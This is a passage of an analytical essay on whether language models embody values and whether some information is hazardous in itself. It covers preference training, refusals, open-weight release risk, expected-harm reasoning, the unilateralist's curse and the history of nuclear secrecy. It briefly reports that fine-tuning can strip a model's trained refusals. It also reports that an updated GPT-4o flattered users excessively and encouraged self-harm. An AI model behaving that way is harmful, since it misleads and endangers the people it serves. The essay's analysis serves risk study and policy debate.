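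In preference training, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the ones they prefer. Murray-Rust and colleagues describe this as training in the direction of what "good" looks like. But raters prefer clear and correct answers as well as polite or fair ones, and the training adjusts the same weights for all of these preferences, so it would be hard to find weights that only the moral preferences explain. Pitt's question about the stadium also applies here, because the result may reflect the raters, some of them Kenyans who earned about a dollar an hour, or the company that told them what to look for.

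Some developers also write rules for how a model should behave, as Anthropic does in Claude's constitution. Miller holds that design documents are evidence of an artifact's values but do not contain them. The evidence is imperfect because, according to Murray-Rust and colleagues, models commonly fail to follow their constitutions. A rule that had no effect on the weights would be evidence only about Anthropic, not Claude.

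Refusals are the clearest case. A developer who trains a model to decline requests for help with a biological weapon has the moral aim of preventing deaths. An open-weight model comes without the application's filters, so its refusals have to come from the trained weights. This training has little other use, and it may make the model less helpful to legitimate researchers. Even if a company trains refusals to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity, they protect its reputation only because other people think the harm would be wrong, so the company's reason still depends on a moral value. If Miller's principle is sound, a model with trained refusals embodies a value.

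His point about durability applies less well to AI models. A subway is very hard to rebuild, but a little fine-tuning can change a model's answers, as it did with Qwen 2, and may also remove its refusals.

A base model has completed only the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. It has no preference training, behaviour rules or trained refusals, so most of this argument does not apply to it. Murray-Rust and colleagues report that base models' political leanings follow those of their training text. These leanings are not yet values in Miller's sense, because the weights that reproduce a slanted article are the same ones that predict it, and predicting text is the model's purpose.

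Murray-Rust and colleagues reject the suggestion, which they attribute to Neuman, that a model might offer a view from everywhere because it represents so many kinds of people. They argue that somebody chose which text to train the model on and which to leave out, so its answers reflect a particular point of view. They are right about the selection, but somebody also chooses the books in a public library, and we don't usually conclude that the collection has moral views. A base model trained on lightly filtered text is probably the best candidate for a neutral language model.

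### Effects on users' priorities

Verbeek's idea that an artifact changes its user can be tested experimentally, without relying on anyone's private experience. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, recruited 200 American adults and asked each to write advice on three real dilemmas. In one, a person has to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where they are with a partner. After each dilemma, participants filled in 19 items of a standard values questionnaire, rating from 1 to 6 how much they resembled the person each item described. The researchers then calculated how much weight each participant gave to personal interests, such as achievement and independence, relative to social ones, such as caring for others.

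Nobody used AI for the first and third dilemmas. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned people to four groups of 50. Three groups each talked with a different model (ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini) for up to ten minutes, and the fourth read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. The models had instructions to act as a "thinking partner" without recommending a decision or advocating any values.

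| Model | Shift towards personal interests, compared with readers | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.43 points | 0.51 |
| Claude | 0.38 points | 0.46 |
| Gemini | 0.31 points | 0.37 |

Most of the shift came from higher ratings for self-enhancement, which covers values such as achievement and power. Participants did not report a comparable fall in concern for others. By the third dilemma, the differences from the readers had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08 points, and none was statistically significant. People's opinions of their model did not predict how much their ratings had shifted.

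So instructions to stay neutral did not make the conversations neutral in their effects. It is less clear that values in the models caused the shift. Rahman and colleagues think the most plausible explanation starts with the Western outlook that other researchers have found in commercial models, but they did not test this. People who talked to a model also spent 12 to 14 minutes on the second task, compared with 9 for the readers, and the extra time to reflect could explain some or all of the difference. No group discussed the dilemma with another person, and a friend who asked good questions might have had the same effect. The researchers also did not score whether the advice itself became more self-interested. The experiment gives some support to Verbeek, though the effect had largely gone by the next task. It gives little support to the claim that the models contain individualistic values.

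### The demand for political neutrality

The July 2025 executive order on federal purchases of language models calls for "neutral, nonpartisan" tools. This demand is hard to reconcile with the value-neutrality thesis, which holds that artifacts cannot contain values. If the thesis were true, every model would already comply and the order would have no purpose. The order makes sense only if developers can either put political values into a model or keep them out.

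Keeping values out of a model also involves values. A developer who wants even-handed answers has to decide which questions have two reasonable sides and which have one correct answer, and then train the model accordingly. Murray-Rust and colleagues argue that people who call a model biased always mean biased relative to some standard, often without naming it. Here the government, as the buyer, supplies the standard. It is entitled to do that, but the model will still reflect values because it will be even-handed only by the government's standard.

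Checking whether a model complies is also awkward. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite an audit in which the framing of the conversation explained about 90% of the variation in answers to a political questionnaire. The same model might therefore pass or fail depending on how the tester set up the questions.

### Values and danger

Miller thinks that rejecting the value-neutrality thesis has practical consequences. He imagines that most people have turned into flesh-eating zombies and that the survivors are considering building death camps for them. If the camps are neutral objects, the survivors need only ask whether using them on zombies is justified. If the camps are evil in themselves, Miller argues, nobody should build them even in this situation. He considers the expectation of misuse a weaker reason not to build something, because the builder would have to weigh the bad uses against the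 good ones.

This may be right about death camps, whose whole purpose was murder, but it does not apply to a general-purpose model, whose developers have many purposes, most of them harmless. Under Miller's principle, the clearest value in a model is the aim of preventing harm that lies behind its refusals, and that is no reason to restrict the model. A sea dike embodies safety, and nobody thinks that makes it dangerous. Someone who shows that a model contains values therefore still has to say which values they are and what harm they would cause.

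An object that contains no values can still be dangerous, so the imagined virologist could see no moral content in a pathogen sequence and still want to limit access to it. Expected misuse may be a weaker kind of reason than inherent evil, as Miller says, but it can easily be strong enough to justify limiting access when the possible harm is very large.

Pitt also worries that people who find values in machines will blame the machines for their own actions. Miller answers that neutrality can be an excuse too, since weapons dealers evade responsibility by saying they only provide neutral tools. Heyndels holds that people remain responsible for the values they build into artifacts, so the two sides hardly disagree on this point.

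Settling whether Pitt is right would therefore give little support to either the tool view or the hazard view. A base model is about as close to value-free as a language model can be, but nobody has trained it to refuse a request for help with a weapon.

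## The case that some information is dangerous in itself

According to the hazard view, some true information makes serious harm more likely once more people have it. This is a claim about consequences, so it can be true even if artifacts don't contain values. Proponents usually start from Bostrom's concept of an information hazard, which covers information that might spread as well as information that already has.

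### Data, ideas and attention

Bostrom sorts these risks partly by the kind of information people pass on. A *data hazard* comes from specific, detailed information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or a blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, even without such detail. For example, the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared team needs to work out the rest. Even the news that somebody has succeeded can help rivals, because they then know that such a bomb is possible.

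An *attention hazard* can arise from information that is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from, and public discussion of the most worrying ones narrows the search. If officials talk constantly about defending against viral weapons, an adversary may conclude that viruses are more promising than explosives. Something like this seems to have happened when American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin its own biological programme, as Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) recount in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*.

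A language model could create all three hazards, because it can supply data, suggest an approach the user had not thought of, and point out which known approach is most likely to work. Bostrom puts the danger from a machine's own ingenuity and agency in a separate category, "artificial intelligence hazard".

His catalogue also includes film spoilers and a rival job applicant who knows more, so calling something an information hazard tells us little about how bad it is. A post written for Convergence Analysis, a research group, stresses that a hazard is only a risk and may never cause harm. It advises against applying the label to a whole field such as biology.

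Bostrom only catalogues harms, and he is cautious about what to do. In many cases he thinks the best response is to do nothing, since information may be so beneficial that societies produce too little of it even after allowing for the hazards. Where a response is needed, it can be milder than censorship. A funder can invest less in certain kinds of research, and where the danger comes from people knowing only part of the truth, the remedy may be to tell them more.

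Bostrom also warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the idea is valuable. Margaret Thatcher tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a book by Peter Wright that Bostrom calls rather dull, and it became a bestseller. Restrictions on information have also often served special interests. Bostrom quotes Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to secrets is many insiders' main source of power, so it is unsurprising that they see publication as a threat to national security.

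Bostrom ends by describing two possible policies without choosing between them. Universities could give up their unquestioning commitment to pursuing truth and let outsiders help decide which fields to promote and which to impede. Or they could keep inquiry almost entirely free and accept the resulting harms. He suggests that the best reason for the second policy may itself be an information hazard, because norms of truthfulness are fragile and each convenient exception could weaken them.

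### Copying, recall and scarce materials

Lewis and colleagues argue that the main security concern in biology is shifting from materials, such as samples of a virus, to information. Materials and information behave differently once they leave their owner's control. The table compares five things on the properties that matter most for controlling them, and its last row assumes that the developer has published the weights.

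| | Cost of another copy | Recall after release | Use by many at once | Visibility of transfer | Scarce material needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | A few dollars | Impractical | One user per hammer | Low | None |
| Gun | Usually hundreds of dollars | Partial, through seizure or buy-backs | One user per gun | Varies with the law on sales | Little |
| Enriched uranium | Very high | Possible if inspectors can find it | No, each kilogram is in one place | High where inspectors keep accounts | It is the scarce material |
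| Pathogen sequence | Almost nothing | Practically impossible | Unlimited | Very low | None to read it, but laboratory supplies to use it |
| Model weights | Almost nothing | Practically impossible | Unlimited, given enough computers | Very low after the first download | Computing hardware, plus whatever the user's plan requires |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses two OpenAI models to show that a developer can recall a closed model but not an open-weight one. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. The *International AI Safety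 Report 2026* adds that the developer of an open-weight model can publish a fix but cannot make anyone install it.

Transfers are also hard to detect. A hosting site can count downloads, but *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that people can then pass copies on without the developer's knowledge.

Closed weights are more like uranium, because a company can keep them under guard in a few places. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but it casts doubt on whether data centres could withstand the most capable attackers. A single theft or a decision to publish would put the weights in the bottom row of the table.

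Several of these contrasts are only matters of degree. Nobody could collect all the world's hammers either, and millions of people use hammers at once because factories make them cheaply. A private gun sale may leave no more trace than a copied file. The clearest difference in kind is that someone who hands over a file still has it, so a thief can supply any number of people with one stolen file but can arm only one person with a stolen gun.

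Scarce materials can make information easier to control. A genetic sequence can't infect anyone until someone with a laboratory makes the organism. The scarce materials, machines and services needed for this can act as chokepoints, which a government can control. Lewis and colleagues note that even with perfect knowledge, only something like a large state could build a nuclear weapon, whereas one person could exploit a flaw in a bank's software. They infer that the same information can be hazardous in the hands of a rogue state but harmless in the hands of a would-be terrorist. So "dangerous in itself" is slightly misleading, because the danger depends on who might use the information and what else they have.

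Information costs almost nothing to copy, cannot be recalled once shared, and can spread unseen. These properties would make publishing something dangerous hard to undo, but they do not show that any particular information is dangerous, since a bread recipe has them too.

### Expected harm

A rough way to estimate the danger is to multiply four quantities:

expected added harm = *N* × *s* × *u* × *L*

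Here *N* is the number of people who can use the tool or information, *s* is the share of them with hostile intent, *u* is the increase in a hostile user's chance of success, and *L* is the loss from each success. The table shows two cases with invented numbers, with losses measured only in deaths.

| Input (all figures invented) | Ordinary tool | Mass-casualty capability |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 1 million |
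| Share who intend to kill | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Increase in chance of success | 1 percentage point | 1 percentage point |
| Deaths per success | 1 | 1 million |
| **Expected added deaths** | **1** | **10,000** |

The ordinary tool only slightly increases an attacker's chance of success, because a murderer without a hammer can usually find another weapon. Although the dangerous capability has only one hostile user and the ordinary tool has 100, the result is 10,000 times worse for the dangerous capability because each success kills a million times as many people.

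But the result depends just as much on *u*. If the dangerous capability raised the attacker's chance of success by one in a million instead of one in a hundred, the expected number of added deaths would fall from 10,000 to 1, the same as for the hammer. If he could get the same help from a library, it would fall to zero. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this reasoning to marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what existing models, search engines, books and other means already allow. An open model that only repeats what is cheap and accessible elsewhere adds very little, but according to the framework, most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically. People who agree that a pandemic would be catastrophic can therefore reach opposite conclusions about releasing a model if they disagree about *u*.

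The value of *u* also depends on who the attackers are. Lewis and colleagues argue that if the likely attackers are few and highly skilled, publishing an easily discovered fact does little harm, because they probably know it or would soon find it. If there are many unskilled attackers, most of them might be unable to discover the same fact alone. They compare a dangerous project to a puzzle in which the pieces that are hardest to discover are the most hazardous to publish. A piece matters less if many others are still missing.

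Limits on access work mainly by reducing *N* and *s*. If the owner of the dangerous capability shares it with only 1,000 people, expected deaths fall from 10,000 to 10, even if screening does not lower the share with hostile intent. However, the formula leaves out any good that the other 999,000 people would have done with it. The same terms apply to the earlier question of whether a model should refuse a type of request. Refusing one hostile user prevents harm of roughly *u* × *L*, but averaged over everyone who asks, a refusal prevents only *s* × *u* × *L*, which has to be weighed against the benefit that legitimate users lose.

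Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) develop a much more detailed version in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They estimate how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely each step of an attack is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. They first estimate the harm without AI, then ask how a model would change each number. Their companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), treats a higher chance of success, more attacks, and the ability to hit bigger or better-defended targets as separate effects. The simple formula counts only the higher chance of success, so it can understate the harm. If a model doubled the number of attacks, their chance of success and the damage from each success, total harm would rise eightfold.

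Judging releases one at a time can also understate the total risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in marginal risk can add up. Suppose a developer may release any model that raises an attacker's chance of success by no more than 1 percentage point compared with what is already available. Ten successive releases could each meet that limit and together raise the chance by 10 points.

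All of these calculations depend on uncertain inputs. Murray and colleagues say there is very little data on harm that AI has caused, so they ask experts for a range of values for each input and run many simulations to see how the uncertainties combine. They have tested the method mainly on cyberattacks. For biological weapons, they note that the lack of recent attacks at least sets an upper bound. An expert's guess about the share of hostile users could easily be wrong by a factor of 100, which would make the estimate of harm wrong by the same factor. The formula is probably more useful for finding which input people disagree about than for producing a reliable total.

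### The unilateralist's curse

Several people often hold the same dangerous information, and any one of them can release it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine scientists working on an HIV vaccine who accidentally create an airborne strain of the virus. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too risky. One disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

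Suppose that a release would do more harm than good and that 20 people each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead. The chance that all 20 hold back is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The chance that at least one of them releases the information is therefore

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

More generally, if *k* people each have a probability *p* of making this mistake, the chance of a release is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*, which approaches certainty as *k* grows.

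Nobody in this example is selfish or reckless. Each person tries to estimate the value of a release to everyone, but each estimate has some random error. The most optimistic person acts, so the outcome depends on the highest estimate, not the average. Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's worth.

The 64% figure depends on the errors being independent. If all 20 people relied on the same adviser and always made the same mistake, the chance would stay at 5%. Real groups fall in between, since colleagues share much of their evidence and training. With ten independent AI developers and the same 5% error rate, the chance that at least one wrongly publishes its weights would be about 40%. This calculation leaves out companies' commercial reasons to publish or withhold a model.

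Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity: people in this situation should be less willing to act alone than their own judgment suggests. They can share their evidence, hold a vote or follow an existing institution's rules. Someone who cannot consult the others can assume that their own estimate is the highest and lower it accordingly. None of these methods always works. Sharing the evidence may spread the information in question, and if each country follows its own laws, the country with the most permissive laws decides for everyone.

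The curse also works in reverse, so a system that gives many people a veto is likely to suppress too much information. For example, if any one of 20 reviewers can block a paper, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a worthwhile one, they will block about 64% of worthwhile papers.

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may favour people who acted alone. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with the same access presumably thought he should not. The forum essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis, and argues that people who want restraint should point to specific harms instead of relying on a general rule of deference. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successful mavericks may simply be easier to remember. They also think earlier scholars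 may have been too deferential, so a push towards acting alone did some good, whereas modern science already rewards originality.

The essay is right that the curse cannot show that a particular release would be harmful. The 64% figure applies only if releasing the information is a mistake, which is often what people disagree about. But once there is separate evidence of serious harm, the number of people who could release the information is a good reason for each of them to be cautious.

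Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, also accepts the mathematics but thinks that institutions often deal with the problem already. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on despite early signs of side effects, because many later stages of testing are there to catch them. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, under-regulated areas and new technologies, and says that future AI combines all three. No later stage of testing can recall model weights once someone has published them.

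### What secrecy costs defenders and scientists

People who want to prevent an attack may need the same information as the attacker. Lewis and colleagues describe how researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin in 2013, claimed that existing antitoxins did not work against it, and withheld its genetic sequence. Withholding the sequence limited the number of groups that could work on a treatment and made the claim harder to check. When other laboratories later studied strains of the organism, their findings contradicted the claim and showed that the researchers had overestimated the danger.

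The same objection applies to models. Casper and colleagues report that releasing DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, let independent researchers study the safety of a system close to the most advanced. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) accepts that open weights can help safety research, but says that publishing a model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction would still be irresponsible.

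Lewis and colleagues reply that the choice is rarely between complete openness and complete secrecy. They would release information in whatever way helps defenders most relative to attackers. For example, database operators could verify their users, and researchers could report a result without drawing attention to its possible misuse. Lewis and colleagues also suggest that jargon and the tacit knowledge that papers leave out provide some protection. That protection may weaken as language models get better at explaining specialist papers to beginners.

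Deciding early whether to publish also helps. If officials try to suppress a paper just before publication, the dispute draws attention to the result and shows attackers what experts fear. It can even reward researchers who want notoriety.

A broader objection is that almost all science is dual-use. Research on how a common medicine works might help someone counteract it, and Bostrom notes that even lower infant mortality carries some risk of overpopulation. Lewis and colleagues agree that no clear line separates safe from hazardous biology. If possible misuse were enough to justify control, governments could control most of biology.

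They ask how much capacity for harm a result adds to what is already widely available. Most research would pass easily because it adds little or because the worst outcome is limited. They judge that the botulinum sequence was more useful for terror than for global catastrophe, which favours at least limited disclosure. They would want a much better reason to publish a result that might help someone create a vaccine-resistant smallpox virus.

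This narrows the problem considerably, but somebody still has to judge the cases in the middle. Researchers build their careers on publication, so they may underestimate the risk. Bostrom suggests bringing in less prejudiced outsiders, but Kantrowitz pointed out that security officials have interests of their own. A mixed panel would probably do better than either group alone, if no single member could block a paper.

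### Tiny probabilities and vast losses

More troublingly, a censor could apparently use the expected-harm formula to justify banning almost any paper by imagining a way it might end the world. There are about 8 billion people, so even a one-in-a-billion chance that a paper leads to human extinction amounts to 8 expected deaths. Counting everyone who might have lived in the future could make the number enormous. Bostrom holds that existential risks, which threaten human extinction or the permanent destruction of humanity's potential, can deserve substantial concern even when they are very unlikely.

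One reply is that restrictions also carry small chances of enormous losses. The banned paper might have shown how to stop a natural pandemic. The surveillance needed to enforce the ban might help a government establish a permanent dictatorship, which Bostrom also counts among the existential risks. Since both allowing and restricting information carry a remote risk of catastrophe, the size of the possible loss is not enough to decide between them.

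It also helps to require a specific account of how the harm would happen. Murray and colleagues break each scenario into steps so that others can dispute the estimate for each step. They point out that American aviation rules already use tiny probabilities. The rules limit failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely to less than one in a billion flight hours. But aircraft engineers can test parts and count failures. Armstrong observes that there is so little data on rare disasters that estimates depend heavily on the model behind them, and different people therefore reach very different conclusions.

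Lewis and colleagues think that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating it can do much more harm than overestimating it. That seems reasonable for research related to smallpox, where the route to a catastrophe is fairly clear. Applying it everywhere would bring back the original problem, because the least understood research would face the tightest limits. It makes more sense to be cautious only where there is some evidence that the information would raise an attacker's chance of success.

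The mass-casualty example above assumes that the capability raises an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point, so it does not depend on a one-in-a-billion chance. Experiments can at least partly test whether an increase of that size is realistic.

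## Nuclear weapons information since 1939

Governments have restricted information about nuclear weapons for more than 80 years, but physicists were the first to try, before any government had a bomb programme.

### The attempt to withhold fission results

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, a process called fission, the nucleus releases energy. If it also releases enough neutrons, these can split more nuclei in a chain reaction. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about chain reactions since 1933, five years before the discovery of fission. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart uses letters and interviews to reconstruct Szilard's response. In 1935 Szilard proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists found the idea of scientific secrecy alien, and they correctly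 thought that the chain reaction he then had in mind would not work.

Szilard was in New York when he heard about fission in January 1939. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, and Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst. In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the French research, to warn him about bombs and say that a cable might follow. No cable came for weeks, and Joliot's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

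The Columbia group had found the same thing, and Fermi agreed to delay its paper after the others outvoted him. At the end of March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a more detailed plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals to secure credit for their discoveries, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would share manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, and a competing group in Washington promised to cooperate.

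Joliot refused in early April. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and his team doubted that everyone would keep to a pact proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. They expected private copies to reach Germany anyway. An American news service had also wrongly reported that the Washington group had already published the same result.

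The Columbia group then released its papers, and on 22 April the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. The estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. One of them warned the British government, and others wrote to the German education ministry and war office. Weart concludes that the French paper set off official research in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

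The episode resembles the unilateralist's curse, because one laboratory's decision ended everyone's restraint. But the French expected others to publish, which made their own silence look disadvantageous and pointless, so their decision was not simply a misjudgment of the danger. A more credible agreement might have changed their minds, and Weart thinks they would have found the plan more plausible if Fermi or Niels Bohr had written to them.

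The Americans tried again in 1940. Szilard held back his own paper on reactors and persuaded a graduate student to withhold a thesis. A government committee declined to help, and an admiral observing one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves. In June, two Berkeley physicists published a result that bore directly on making plutonium, because they had not seen the connection. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, used his place on a National Research Council committee to ask journal editors to send him fission papers for review before printing them. Within weeks his group controlled all American publication on fission.

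Breit's plan was much like the one that failed. He also promised authors that their papers would eventually appear with the original dates. But he had an official position, most important American papers passed through a few editors, and France was falling to the German army. When Berkeley researchers discovered plutonium that winter, they submitted letters to the *Physical Review*, but according to Bernstein's *Secrets*, the details stayed out of print until after the war.

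### Effects in Germany and the Soviet Union

The most important withheld result was probably a measurement by Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson, which showed that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. This meant that graphite, a form of carbon, would work in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep it secret, but the physicist who administered the Columbia group persuaded him to agree. German scientists concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of.

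The Germans were wrong about graphite because of their own faulty measurement later in 1940, not because American secrecy misled them, as people sometimes say. The secrecy mattered because a published American figure might have led them to check that measurement. Weart says only that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war, and even that may be too strong. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, writes that Germany decided around October 1941 not to attempt anything like the American project. Better data on graphite would not necessarily have changed that decision. The secrecy also disadvantaged an ally, the British, who Weart reports continued to regard carbon as an unlikely choice.

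MacKenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, report that Soviet intelligence knew about Western bomb research by September 1941. Soviet physicists had also written to their Academy of Sciences about uranium in 1939, possibly because of the French publication. According to a popular story, American secrecy gave the Soviets a further clue in 1942, when the young physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. The inference is plausible, because a sudden gap in a busy field is easy to notice, and it fits Bostrom's warning about clumsy suppression. But at most, Flerov gave Soviet leaders another reason to believe what their spies had already told them.

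### Information that is "born classified"

In August 1945 the US government published an official history of the bomb project, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*. It includes the story of Szilard's campaign and Joliot's refusal. Dennis notes that it contains much about the uranium bomb but little about the plutonium bomb. By then everyone knew from Hiroshima that a bomb was possible, which the designers had not known when they started.

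Scientists and politicians then argued about how much secrecy to keep in peacetime. *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how nine young physicists wrote a manuscript on the futility of scientific secrecy, which itself became a test of what people were allowed to say. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, the first draft of the Atomic Energy Act would have left basic science open and restricted only the related technical information. Legislators struggled to separate the two, so the final 1946 Act restricted nearly all information about atomic energy.

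The Act calls this information "Restricted Data". It is "born classified", meaning that the restriction applies as soon as the information exists, whereas normally an official has to decide that something is secret. Officials decide only whether to lift the restriction. The Act also covers information that private people work out without government help. Quist points out that someone could produce Restricted Data and then not be allowed to possess it because they lack a security clearance.

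A new Act in 1954 kept this rule but let officials publish data that posed no "undue risk", whereas the old test had ruled out any adverse effect on security. President Eisenhower wanted American companies and friendly countries to build nuclear reactors. The United States had assumed that helping a country build a reactor would help it build a bomb. It now shared the technology and relied on safeguards to prevent military use. Dennis thinks that India and Israel both applied knowledge from civilian programmes to their weapons, so the change probably did some harm.

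The government has rarely needed to go to court to control information that private people produced. One case in the table comes from Zhang and Henderson's *AI "Born Secret"?*, and the others come from Quist.

| Date | Private source | Government action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | *Scientific American*, with an article on the hydrogen bomb | Asked for deletions | The magazine cut several sentences and destroyed 3,000 printed copies |
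| Mid-to-late 1960s | Four companies researching centrifuges to enrich uranium | Asked them to stop | All four complied |
| 1976 | John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a bomb on paper | Classified his work | Distributing it became illegal |
| 1979 | *The Progressive*, with an article on the hydrogen bomb | Sued | The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere |
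| 2001 | Developers of a laser process for separating isotopes | Declared some of their information Restricted Data | First use of a 1998 rule on private information |

### United States v. Progressive

The writer Howard Morland wanted to show that the basic idea behind the hydrogen bomb was not really secret. He interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees, put together what he learned and wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine. The government sued in 1979 to stop publication. It accepted that the science was in the public domain but argued that the article explained concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another." With some apprehension, the judge granted a preliminary injunction.

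Someone else then published essentially the same information. An injunction against one magazine could no longer keep it secret, so the government dropped the lawsuit and the court lifted the injunction. No higher court decided whether the government can stop a private citizen from publishing conclusions drawn from public sources.

Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a review of Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, raises the possibility that the government leaked the secret itself by trying to suppress Morland's drawings. This idea has some merit, because readers who heard about the lawsuit could infer that Morland was at least close to right, which they could not have known from coming across the article in an ordinary issue. The government's argument about combining public facts was still reasonable, since facts scattered across many sources are less useful to most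 people than a clear explanation in one place.

### Three physicists and a library

In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began testing how close a country could get to designing a nuclear weapon using only public information. The National Security Archive (2025) has published declassified records of the "Nth Country Experiment", named after the unknown next country to acquire the bomb. The laboratory asked two physicists with new PhDs to design a credible nuclear weapon with a militarily significant yield. A third joined in 1965, and one of the original two left in 1966.

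The experimenters could use only unclassified literature and unclassified technical help, including computers. The committee overseeing them communicated only in writing, because they might have inferred from a raised eyebrow that they were on the right track. They still needed security clearances, because any weapon design they produced would be classified from the moment they created it.

They finished their design in about three years of part-time work, and it had a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. James Frank, an experienced weapons designer, later told them that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of about the same order as Hiroshima. They did not think they could design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing it.

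This is strong evidence that secrecy could not stop a capable team from designing a basic fission bomb by the 1960s, but much weaker evidence that anyone could build one. Frank suggested that not just any three physicists would have succeeded, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and the laboratory had chosen them for their ability to do independent research. They also knew that a bomb was possible and had two decades of published physics to draw on. The exercise assumed that their imaginary country had explosives plants, workshops and a supply of plutonium. Plutonium was the largest expense, since the plants to make it would cost about $60 million, plus $10 million a year to run with several hundred staff.

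The Energy Department still withholds the list of public sources that the physicists used. Each source was unclassified, but a list of the useful ones would save a new team much of the searching. The Archive therefore seems right that design information deserves special protection.

### What written instructions leave out

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that designing a bomb depends heavily on tacit knowledge. If they are right, stealing the documents is not enough to design one. They conclude that if countries stopped designing weapons and the experienced designers died without training successors, nuclear weapons would in a limited sense be "uninvented", and anyone who wanted them again would have to repeat much of the original work.

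MacKenzie and Spinardi's best evidence comes from countries that tried to copy a bomb that already worked. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists were excellent and had Stalin's full support, but they took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although some of its scientists had worked on the original. MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed American designers, who insisted that their computer programs did not replace human judgment. Only a few dozen people in the United States had full experience of the work.

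Dennis adds two more cases. The founders of the Livermore laboratory had all of Los Alamos's written knowledge in 1952, yet their first two test weapons failed. In 1982, China reportedly gave Pakistan a bomb blueprint and enough enriched uranium for two bombs, but this seems to have done little to speed up Pakistan's own programme.

These delays had other causes too. The Soviet Union had to build a nuclear industry in a country devastated by war, which might have taken four years even if its designers had known everything. Livermore was trying novel designs and materials, so its failures are weaker evidence of whether a team could copy an old weapon. The Nth Country Experiment also counts against the strongest version of the argument, because its physicists had never designed a weapon and still produced a plausible design. That result fits better with the view that tacit knowledge matters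 most when people start making things.

MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves say that people willing to take shortcuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a weapons programme but does not stop it. He also notes that tacit knowledge can become unnecessary over time. Copying DNA with the polymerase chain reaction once required a technician with "golden hands", but laboratories now buy a machine that does it.

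### Secrecy, fissile material and motives

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Today there are nine. Secrecy probably explains only a modest part of the difference. It did not keep the plutonium bomb from the Soviet Union, and the Livermore physicists showed that other countries could design a basic weapon without spies. Secrecy may have done more to slow the spread of hydrogen bombs, which the physicists could not credibly design without a test.

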